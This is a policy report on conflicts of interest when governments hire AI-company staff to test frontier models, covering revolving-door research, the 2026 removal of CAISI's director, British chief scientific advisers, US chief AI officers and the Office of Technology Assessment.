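Researchers disagree about how this movement between regulators and companies, known as the "revolving door", affects officials' work. Some predict that officials who hope for a job at a company will avoid annoying it, leading to regulatory capture if enough of them do so. Others expect these officials to work harder, because tough and skilful enforcement demonstrates their abilities to future employers. The effect depends largely on whether companies hire former officials for their influence with the agency, which gives officials a reason to stay friendly, or for their expertise, which gives them a reason to display it.

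Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found strong evidence of leniency among US patent examiners, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. The researchers linked just over a million applications decided between 2001 and 2016 to the examiners responsible and to the firms that later hired some of them. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't choose easy cases from a favoured firm.

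Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. This is 8.5 to 11.9 extra patents per 100 applications, compared with an overall grant rate of 63%.

Several findings make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later wanted to join it because they admired its work. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, granting them about 5 more patents per 100 applications. Their leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 in weak years. They also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while colleagues who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

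The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. But examiners who left did slightly better than their colleagues on the rest of their work, by the same measure.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, behaved quite differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The paper measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

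SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC were tougher while at the agency. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The tougher results appeared only among lawyers who joined specialist firms, so they aren't easily explained by the best lawyers winning more and receiving better job offers.

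Enforcement was weaker on some measures, however, when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also couldn't include cases that the SEC never brought, where a favour would be easiest to hide. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Revolving Regulators*, the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to help prevent action, including over the Stanford Ponzi scheme. The study's average result can be reassuring even if a few cases are very bad. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

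For bank regulators, the evidence is broader but less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former US regulators. They found that more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what we would expect if officials traded leniency for jobs. They suggest that officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, which would give them a reason to favour complex rules over leniency. They admit that the test is somewhat naive, since it tracks flows of workers and can't detect favours in individual decisions.

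The patent and SEC results may differ because the jobs are different. A patent examiner can please a law firm by granting its client's patent, and supervisors mostly approve examiners' decisions without much checking. An SEC lawyer's cases, by contrast, go through the courts, where defence firms can see which lawyers are good at the work.

### How far the findings apply to AI testing

CAISI and AISI can't fine a company or block a model's release, so their testers can do fewer favors for a future employer than a patent examiner can. In much of their work, ambition probably makes testers search harder for flaws, because getting past a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that AI companies pay for, and the companies may publish the result. In documents accompanying recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer.

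Other parts of the job offer more room for favours. Testers must decide how long to keep trying before they conclude that a model can't do something dangerous, and whether a borderline result belongs in the summary for ministers. Few outsiders will see these decisions. The patent study is a better guide to them than the SEC study. Its finding about prospective employers is especially worrying here because a patent examiner can choose among many law firms, while most of the obvious employers for a frontier model tester are companies whose models the office tests.

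A testing office also has its own reasons to avoid a dispute. When companies provide access voluntarily, a harsh report could lead a company to withhold its next model. This risk affects testers equally, whether or not they plan to take a company job, and ethics rules for individuals don't address it. The EU AI Office has legal powers over companies, so the SEC research should apply to it more directly.

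Former company staff may also share assumptions they don't notice. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls this "cultural capture" and gives a possible example from the SEC, where only five of the enforcement lawyers its author identified in 2019 had previously represented shareholders suing companies. An AI office staffed entirely by people from frontier companies might accept the industry's usual testing methods without asking whether they are good enough, even if everyone in the office has sold their shares.

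There is little evidence on whether a past employer affects an official's decisions. In a dataset of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. But those lawyers had worked for firms that defend companies, whereas an engineer hired from an AI company may own part of the company under examination.

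### Safeguards and their costs

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. Senior US officials disclose their financial interests publicly, and many other officials do so confidentially. British civil servants must tell their department about any shareholdings they could use their position to benefit. An ethics officer can then spot a conflict before it affects a decision, and the requirement probably deters few candidates.

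But disclosure works only if people file. Former SEC staff may have to file a statement when they expect to represent someone before the agency, and POGO found some who may have needed to file but didn't. Officials also can't disclose a job they only hope to get, though the patent study suggests such hopes affect decisions.

Selling shares removes the financial stake. US criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, so an official with shares in an AI company must usually sell them or stay off the work. A regulation exempts holdings of up to $15,000, but only in publicly traded securities, so even a small stake in an unlisted company can create a conflict. British departments decide case by case and can instruct a civil servant to sell.

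Unlisted shares are hard to sell. They have no daily market price, the company may have to approve the buyer, and employees often have to wait for an occasional sale that the company organises. Employees who resign usually lose any shares they haven't yet earned through length of service. A stock market listing makes selling easier, though employees often can't sell for the first few months.

Researchers who sell company shares to join the government can give up a lot of money. Suppose a researcher sells $2 million of shares to take a government job at $190,000 a year. If the shares then double in value, the researcher has missed a gain worth more than ten years' salary, though the shares could also halve. The US government lets officials who have to sell postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in Treasury securities or diversified funds, but it doesn't compensate them for missed growth.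 Selling also doesn't stop the company from offering new shares to an official who comes back.

Recusal means staying out of particular cases. US officials should generally avoid any matter involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. This is a small burden on the recruit, but it can leave the office short of testers. An office can reduce this problem by recruiting from several companies. If nine of its twelve testers came from the same company, only three can test that company's models, but if three came from each of four companies, nine can test any one company's models.

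Recusal is much harder for a director, who sets priorities and approves findings for every company. It also wastes some of the expertise the government hired. A former employee may know where a company's testing is weak but have to leave the examination to colleagues who don't.

An American criminal statute prohibits private employers from supplementing a federal employee's pay for government work, so a company can't keep an official on its payroll, and recruits have to accept the full pay cut. But in *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the ban didn't cover lump sums that Boeing had paid to departing executives before they joined the government. A separate ethics rule partly closes this gap by requiring officials to stay out of matters involving a former employer for two years if it gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 knowing they might join the government.

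Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave government. Senior US officials generally can't contact their former agency on someone else's behalf for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that when Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement director, joined Kirkland & Ellis, he could still advise the firm's lawyers behind the scenes. British civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The British rules are not statutory, so a department has little power to enforce them against someone who has already left.

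A company that hires the person who designed a government's tests can learn what those tests check for, even if a lobbying ban keeps the new employee from contacting their old office. Confidentiality agreements help, but it is hard to prove that someone has used general knowledge of a test. A longer ban on joining any AI company would be more effective, but few engineers would accept a job that kept them out of their own field for a year or two afterwards.

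Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency, but they warn that cooling-off periods can discourage talented people from joining an agency. The bank research raises the same concern. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave sooner, and tighter restrictions could make them even harder to attract.

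Better supervision would deter fewer recruits than restricting where they can work afterwards. Patent examiners could favour future employers partly because nobody looked closely at their decisions. A testing office could have two people with different backgrounds review every important judgement, and require them to record why they stopped testing. This would take more staff time.

### The removal of Collin Burns

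In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The Trump administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

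Burns started work on Monday 20 April, and the White House asked him to resign that Thursday afternoon, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anonymous sources told the Post that officials were concerned about Burns's work for Anthropic, and one said that some senior White House figures hadn't known about the appointment in advance.

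The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but gave no reason for dropping Burns.

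The two accounts agree that the department chose Burns and then replaced him. They conflict over whether he had started the job, although someone can start work before the paperwork is complete. The official account doesn't contradict the reported concern about Anthropic. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the specific justification for removing Burns. By then Fall had also left, resigning after three months.

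Dean Ball, who proposed the private regulators described earlier and had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the government had "bumped" Burns because of his association with Anthropic. Ball also wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

Burns would have had a real conflict of interest, leading the office that tests Anthropic's models soon after working at the company and during its dispute with the government. Ethics rules ordinarily address such conflicts by requiring officials to sell shares and recuse themselves from some decisions. Those measures would have limited what Burns could do as director, so the government could reasonably have preferred another candidate from the start. But it had already selected Burns, who, if Ball is right about the stock, had already made the largest financial sacrifice.

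Politically, neither measure could remove the association with Anthropic. Past work for an AI company didn't disqualify people in general, since Christiano remained at CAISI although he had worked at OpenAI. The particular company seems to have mattered, and a candidate can't predict which company will be out of favour next year.

This makes recruitment riskier. A researcher who sells shares and resigns can't easily reverse either decision, while the White House can withdraw its support within a week. Governments could reduce the risk by getting political approval before a candidate sells anything. Some senior White House figures reportedly hadn't known about Burns, which suggests that this approval wasn't in place.

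Independence from companies is also of limited use if officials can't reach findings their own government doesn't welcome. In November 2026, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### Academics and nonprofit evaluators

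Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by hiring academics and staff from nonprofit evaluators. A tenured professor has a secure job to return to and may own no AI shares. Academics also have a professional incentive to publish findings that embarrass a company. Staff from nonprofit evaluators have experience testing models, often from several companies. Such candidates may also be politically safer. Fall, who replaced Burns, had spent his career in the federal government and academia.

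Academics are well suited to some of the work, even if they have never trained a frontier model. A statistician can judge whether a test supports its conclusion, and a biologist can judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory. But academics are less likely to know how a company's internal safeguards work or which shortcuts engineers take before a release. Most universities can't afford to train a frontier model, and outside evaluators often have only black-box access to the companies' models.

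Academics aren't always independent of AI companies either. Some work for them part-time, and others receive research grants or free computing from them. Their students may want jobs at these companies. An ethics office therefore needs to ask a professor many of the questions it would ask a former company employee, even though the sums involved are usually smaller.

Many people who work at nonprofit evaluators used to work at AI companies. Christiano, for instance, left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit research group before joining the government, and the evaluator METR grew out of that group. Nonprofits also depend on companies for access to models, so they share some of a government office's reasons to avoid disputes with those companies. Several have also received money from funders linked to effective altruism, which exposes them to the same political attacks as Horizon.

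The office would make better use of this limited pool by hiring both academics without company ties and former company engineers. The academics could approve the test methods and review the conclusions, while the engineers attack models built by companies they never worked for. The office would still need to hire from industry, but it would not have to rely on anyone's judgement of a former employer.

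## Advisers in every department: chief scientific advisers and chief AI officers

Most British government departments already have a senior post for an outside scientist, called the chief scientific adviser (CSA). The CSA is usually a distinguished academic or engineer who spends a few years advising ministers and checking how officials use evidence. Fellows and secondees also come for a limited time, but the CSA's post is permanent, so the department has a vacancy to fill when a CSA leaves.

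The nearest American counterpart for AI is the chief AI officer, a post federal agencies have had to fill since 2024. These officers manage the government's own use of AI and do not oversee AI companies.

### How the British network works

The government chief scientific adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads the other advisers. Harold Wilson appointed the first, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. The post has no basis in statute, unlike the chief medical officer's.

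The government's membership list, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, names 23 others. Fifteen work in ministerial departments, three in the devolved governments and five in other bodies, such as the Met Office. Nineteen of the 23 are professors, and two are interim appointees.

The Government Office for Science, a small central body under the government chief scientific adviser, supports the network. Under its *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, last updated in March 2025, advisers normally serve three to five years, so between five and eight of the 23 would leave in a typical year. Advisers advise and challenge ministers, check the quality of the science behind policies, oversee expert committees and have at least some influence over research spending.

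To make these departures less disruptive, the office asks departments to start planning a year ahead so that the outgoing adviser can help induct the new one. Most departments also have a deputy CSA, a civil servant who can explain how decisions really get made. The National Science Foundation's pairing of borrowed leaders with permanent deputies worked much the same way.

All the advisers meet every week, which is useful because no scientist knows every subject a department deals with. Lord Krebs, a zoologist who once ran the Food Standards Agency, told the House of Lords that knowing whom to ask is crucial for a chief scientific adviser. An adviser trained in chemistry could recognise a weak argument about AI and find someone qualified to examine it, but testing a frontier model would take a specialist team.

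### BSE and the growth of the network

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle, and people can develop a human form of it by eating infected beef. During the epidemic of the late 1980s and 1990s, ministers constantly sought scientific advice on how it would develop. An inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 and criticised nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers by name, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*.

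CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, interviewed advisers who had served between 1990 and 2010. It says departments appointed more chief scientific advisers in that period partly because of the lessons of BSE (mad cow disease).

The inquiry's report can't explain all of this change. The government chief scientific adviser had issued guidelines on scientific advice in 1997, and the government published stronger ones in July 2000, both before Phillips reported, as the science minister told the Lords in Hansard (2000). When John Beddington took over as government chief scientific adviser in 2008, only a handful of departments had a CSA, according to Civil Service World's *Facts and figures meet government's chief scientific advisers*. Over the next five years he reviewed science advice department by department and installed an adviser in every one. BSE was the argument for more advisers,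 but getting them appointed seems to have taken a persistent person at the centre of government.

### What gives an adviser influence

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee investigated the advisers' role and reported in February 2012. It was worried that the Ministry of Defence had lowered the rank of its CSA and that the culture department had failed to appoint one. Krebs, who chaired the committee, said in the debate on its report that advisers need authority, independence, and access to ministers and policy discussions (Hansard, *Chief Scientific Advisers*, 2012).

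Some advisers had very little access. One told the committee she couldn't recall ever having a meeting with her secretary of state. The Register (2012) reported that another first heard about the government's plan for identity cards on the radio, although he could have advised beforehand on the error rates of biometric checks.

David King, the government's chief scientific adviser during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, is an example of what an adviser with good access can do. King saw that the agriculture ministry was following procedures more than 30 years old. He assembled a team of epidemic modellers, virologists and logistics experts, who recommended culling animals sooner, without waiting for full laboratory results, and extending the cull to neighbouring farms. King took the recommendations to Tony Blair, the government adopted them, and cases fell quickly. This is King's own account,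 as retold by Lord Jenkin in the debate, and the fall in cases doesn't show how much the extra culling contributed. Blair also had a political reason to listen, since he wanted to hold an election that June.

The committee preferred advisers from outside the civil service because their careers don't depend on pleasing the department. It had asked one adviser, a career civil servant, whether a major policy had changed after an election because the evidence had changed. The adviser replied that the overall evidence was the same, but ministers had seen different parts of it.

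Outsiders can come under pressure too. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist and CSA at the energy department, gave a Lords inquiry his views on nuclear research, which differed from a departmental official's. The official complained, and the department's top civil servant reprimanded MacKay, according to Jenkin. MacKay later said he had stopped giving frank views in public and now argued his case inside the department, where he felt people listened.

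Jenkin considered this a failure of the system, but MacKay may have been right about how to be effective. An adviser who embarrasses ministers can lose the access that makes the job worthwhile. Research Professional News' *Chief scientists are not superheroes* (2013) similarly argues that the Lords' recommendations rest on an unrealistic separation between scientific facts and political values. But when advice is private, outsiders can't tell whether a quiet adviser is winning arguments or has stopped arguing.

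Advisers also need money and staff. The committee proposed giving each adviser a budget to commission evidence and a formal role in approving new policies, according to Chemistry World's *House of Lords says that science advisers need to be given funding*. Having a chief scientific adviser didn't protect research spending. Lord Willis told the Lords that the transport department had cut its research budget by 47% and the department for local government by 45%.

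The government fully accepted only eight of the committee's 19 recommendations. It rejected the proposals on outside recruitment, rank and board seats, although the head of the civil service later sent Krebs a more sympathetic clarification. Departments have since partly adopted the committee's proposals.

| What the Lords wanted in 2012 | Government's reply in 2012 | Official guidance in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
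| Every CSA recruited from outside | Not accepted | Usually recruited from outside, with every post advertised externally |
| Rank of director general or higher | Not accepted | Typically director general or director, one rank lower |
| A regular seat on the department's board | Not accepted | Membership of the executive board "where appropriate" |

### A secure post with uneven influence

The network has outlasted several governments and many departmental reorganisations. Lord May, government chief scientific adviser under John Major and Tony Blair, had also worked in the United States for 20 years. He told the Lords in 2012 that Britain probably handled scientific advice better than anywhere else he knew, according to Hansard. But a department can keep the post and still take little notice of the adviser.

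Patrick Vallance, then government chief scientific adviser, led the most thorough official review of the system. Its report, *Realising our ambition through science* (Government Office for Science, 2019), describes science as "weak and fragmented" in some departments and finds that many CSAs lacked the staff and research budget to do the job fully. One senior official said they could understand the technical content of a business case but were "not well equipped to challenge it".

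The review attributes part of the problem to a 1993 policy of separating ownership of scientific expertise from its purchase. Departments came to assume they could outsource science entirely, which damaged scientific leadership inside government. Most companies, by contrast, would say they must do some research themselves to commission it well, which is close to Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

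A 1968 government report called for more specialists in a civil service dominated by generalists. Economists have since fared much better than scientists and engineers. By 2019 economists took part in all the key discussions across departments, while most people in government had come to see science and engineering as work for outside agencies. One adviser at the top of a department may therefore achieve less than many specialists spread through its policy teams.

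A 2007 review recommended that departments consult the government chief scientific adviser and the Treasury before cutting research spending. Twelve years later, Vallance's team made a similar recommendation because departments had not observed the existing controls.

Progress since then has been slow. By March 2023 the government had completed five of the review's 15 recommendations, according to the Government Office for Science's *Realising our ambition through science* (2023). Research spending had risen in the departments without protected budgets, and the transport department's CSA had chaired its research board since 2021. Across government, however, the adviser's role in spending decisions was still unsettled, and departments had trouble recruiting and keeping scientists. The office based this assessment on interviews with departments and the people responsible for carrying out the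 recommendations, who had some reason to judge progress favourably.

The best documented successes also come from the Government Office for Science, whose *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025) describes four. In one, the first chief scientific adviser for policing drew up a plan to test new technologies in small trials before buying them widely. The 2024 budget then gave police science and technology £240 million, because the Treasury had become more confident that the police could manage the money.

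In another case, the health department's CSA helped restart medical research that the pandemic had disrupted. The share of clinical trials that were on schedule and had enough participants rose from under 24% in October 2022 to over 79% by July 2023. But this adviser also runs the national body that funds health research, so much of their influence probably came from that job. The Lords committee had worried about advisers with two roles, and Willis asked how a health CSA who led on policy could also challenge it. A second job can give an adviser more power but make it harder to criticise the department's work.

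During the pandemic, scientists had direct and frequent access to the prime minister through SAGE, a group of experts that the government chief scientific adviser convenes in emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined how well the country had prepared. It concluded that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they received. It also found that advisers had too little freedom to express differing views and that groupthink often weakened their advice. In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry recommended recruiting experts to SAGE openly.

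These findings suggest that the access the Lords emphasised is not enough. Ministers who listen to scientists also need to hear where the scientists disagree and to understand enough to ask why, and the same would be true of advice on AI.

### The European Commission's single adviser

The European Commission tried having one adviser for the whole institution. Its president, José Manuel Barroso, chose Anne Glover, a biologist who had been Scotland's CSA. She started in January 2012, reported to Barroso and had a small staff.

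The post ended when he left office. In July 2014, Greenpeace and other campaign groups urged his successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to abolish it. They argued that it concentrated too much influence in one person whose advice was not open to scrutiny, and they disliked Glover's public support for genetically modified crops. Scientific organisations defended the post, but Juncker let it lapse when he took office that November.

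In 2015 the Commission replaced the post with a Scientific Advice Mechanism, built around a group of seven scientists who keep their jobs elsewhere. Commission staff support the group, and a consortium of European academies reviews the evidence on each question before the group publishes its advice.

Advice from seven people is harder to dismiss than one person's opinion, and because the advice is published, outsiders can see when the Commission ignores it. The group has also outlasted the president who created it. But an adviser who works in the building can object to a bad proposal in its first week, whereas a formal review takes months. Britain has many advisers, so losing one leaves the rest of the network in place.

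### Chief AI officers in American agencies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also began the AI hiring surge, required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office gave them until 27 May 2024 to do so. The officers' duties include coordinating their agency's use of AI, encouraging new applications and managing the risks, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

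A chief AI officer's role covers only AI that the agency itself uses. The officer can ask a company hard questions before the agency buys its product, as any large customer might, but has no authority over what the company does with its other customers and can't inspect a model that the agency isn't using.

The best survey of these posts is Wang, Suzgun and colleagues' *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025). They searched public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024 and interviewed some of the officers. They found that 80 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, including all 24 of the major departments and agencies covered by a federal financial management law. Some of the other 186 may have appointed an officer without announcing it.

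Of the 80 named officers, 89% already had another significant job, most often as chief information officer (29%) or chief data officer (15%). Only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. More than half the officers had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of these seem to have worked in AI.

Wang and colleagues question whether officers with two jobs can give AI governance enough attention. The British experience suggests that the second job also has advantages. A chief information officer already has staff, a budget and authority over the agency's computer systems, while a newcomer might have none of these. But the same person may then be responsible both for getting an AI system into use quickly and for deciding whether it is safe enough, a kind of conflict that worried the Lords.

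About 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The rest asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million for a much larger operation. That average is slightly more than the National Science Foundation paid for one borrowed scientist in 2017. Jules Polonetsky, who was a chief privacy officer at two technology companies in the early 2000s, warned in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that such posts can be "just for show" if the holders have no real power.

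The appointment of chief AI officers coincided with better compliance. Only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order had published the AI plans it required. In 2024, 86% of the 35 largest agencies published a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. The White House was also paying much closer attention by then, so the improvement can't all be credited to the officers. The plans were uneven. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 60% reported writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 21% explained in detail how their safeguards worked.

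### The same title with a new purpose

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the chief AI officers, as Brookings notes, while 18F closed within weeks. The officer role may have survived because the title costs little and most of the officers also had other jobs.

The purpose of the post changed, however, between the Biden and Trump administrations. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compares the two administrations' rules and their councils of chief AI officers. The Biden administration required agencies to manage risks as they adopted AI, with minimum safeguards for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration kept some of these safeguards but wanted officers mainly to remove obstacles and get AI into use faster. An officer who delayed a risky system might therefore have been judged more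 harshly in 2026 than in 2024.

Denford and colleagues see the same change in the councils' membership. They identified 17 members under Biden, with backgrounds that included health, law, science and budgeting. They identified nine under Trump, with more of them from cybersecurity and operations. They report that 89% of the Trump members had come from another government job, compared with 19% of the Biden members.

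The change in membership is much weaker evidence than the change in the written rules. On a council of nine, one member changes the result by 11 percentage points. The researchers also classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by their current job. Both lists include a secretary of state, who is unlikely to have spent much time on the details of AI governance.

Faster adoption still gives these officers plenty to examine. Federal AI contracts rose from 961 in 2024 to 1,743 in 2026, by the researchers' count, and a poor choice of supplier could be expensive or dangerous. But an officer's experience of judging suppliers will help the government oversee AI companies only if it moves the officer, or what the officer has learned, to a body with that job.

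### Where former chief AI officers go

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in autumn 2026, followed 27 former chief AI officers. It found that the role mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

This is what one would expect if most of them had been chief information or data officers who took on AI as an extra duty. A year or two with a second title is unlikely to turn a computer systems manager into an AI specialist. The group is also small, about a third of the number of officers agencies had named by October 2024, and the first people to leave may differ from those who stay.

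Travis Hoppe spent 15 years in federal service, moved from research on proteins into data science, and became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He then took the same title at the company GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

In July, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer and a member of Trump's council, was returning to Palantir, the data analysis company he came from. His successor will inherit the office and its powers, but anything Barbaccia learned about which AI systems work in government will be more useful to Palantir than to the government unless his former colleagues learned it too.

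## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Chief scientific advisers and chief AI officers work for ministers and agency heads. Legislators have to question those departments and agencies, usually without experts of their own. For about two decades, the US Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out what Congress could do about them. Congress closed OTA in 1995, although the office had earned respect in both parties.

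The idea for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came from legislators who disliked depending on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied for advice on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a report by Congress's in-house research department, the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Legislators who need AI companies to explain AI to them are in a similar position. By the early 1970s Congress was also arguing with the Nixon administration over a supersonic airliner, missile defences and the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and the administration had most of the engineers. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972, and OTA started work in 1974.

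### How OTA worked

The act put a board of twelve legislators in charge of the office, six from the Senate and six from the House. Each party held half of each chamber's seats on the board, regardless of its size in Congress, and the chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years, decided which studies to begin and authorised their release.

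OTA's board checked that the office had followed its procedures, but members could still dislike the results. Peter Blair, then an assistant director, gave an example in a 1994 talk reprinted in *The OTA Legacy*, an archive the office published when it closed. One board member voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry, then issued a press release the next day criticising some of its policy options. Blair thought the member had behaved properly, because the vote was about the quality of the work and the press release was about his constituents' interests.

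Most studies began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board and the director could start studies too, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. OTA staff often had far more requests than they could accept. They considered whether the office had the resources for a study and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan.

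Once the board approved a proposal, OTA assembled a project team and an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA deliberately chose people who disagreed and didn't ask them for consensus. Blair reasoned that if consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have needed the study. Contractors supplied much of the analysis, and up to 100 outside reviewers commented on a draft. OTA's panels and workshops involved nearly 5,000 outsiders a year.

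OTA's final reports described several policy options and their consequences but seldom recommended one. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber links experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve. OTA fits this idea well because it answered to both parties in both chambers and so had good reason to stay neutral.

A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overhead. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 publications, including shorter background papers and technical memoranda. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995.

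In its last years OTA had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. *The Assessment Process*, OTA's description of its methods, reports that 58% of the researchers had PhDs and about 40% were temporary appointees recruited for particular studies. This seems a better use of fixed-term experts than most of the arrangements covered so far, because the temporary appointees brought current knowledge of a field while permanent staff knew how to run an assessment and what a committee could use.

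The act also required federal agencies to supply data on request and let the board subpoena witnesses and documents. But it barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. An office under the same rules today could examine an AI company's test results but couldn't run its own tests on a frontier model.

### How the office earned trust

Politics affected OTA in its early years even though its board had equal numbers from each party. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. This account comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which supports reviving the office.

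The board responded by giving up its role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979 and stayed for 13 years, deliberately avoided partisan fights. Blair considered the separation from members' offices crucial to OTA's reputation for objectivity. By 1988 an Associated Press headline described OTA as a "nonpartisan player".

### The missile defence dispute

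The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, tested OTA's independence. In 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, on whether weapons such as lasers could provide such a shield. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later said its message was that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

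The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, questioned its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request.

That November the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique of OTA. Heritage considered the office's quality controls generally as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. But it accused at least one OTA division of trying to discredit missile defence and claimed Carter had disclosed highly sensitive information. It also objected that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, which is a reasonable objection because Gibbons had chosen them himself. Heritage worried most about work that the board had neither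 requested nor reviewed, which suggests that OTA took a risk by publishing on such a contentious subject in a shorter format.

The accusations continued. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that OTA had been obsessed with proving Reagan's programme wrong and dangerous.

OTA did not lose its funding over any of this at the time. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, yet Congress raised the limit on OTA's staff from 139 to 143 for the 1985 budget year. In that sense OTA passed the test of independence, since it published and defended an unwelcome finding and still kept its funding for another decade.

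The paper's effect on policy is much harder to establish. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but many other scientists doubted it too, and cost and the end of the Cold War also mattered.

The same difficulty applies to OTA's influence in general. A New York Times article reprinted in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* credits OTA studies with pivotal roles in debates on subjects from genetic engineering to telecommunications. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* finds that OTA's work had a clear, identifiable effect only occasionally. This is partly because OTA was neutral. A report that presents five options without recommending one is hard to check against later laws. Committees could also drop a bad idea because of a study, and that influence would not appear in any law.

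### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies. By March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, who was in charge of that budget, had announced that he would end OTA's funding, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995).

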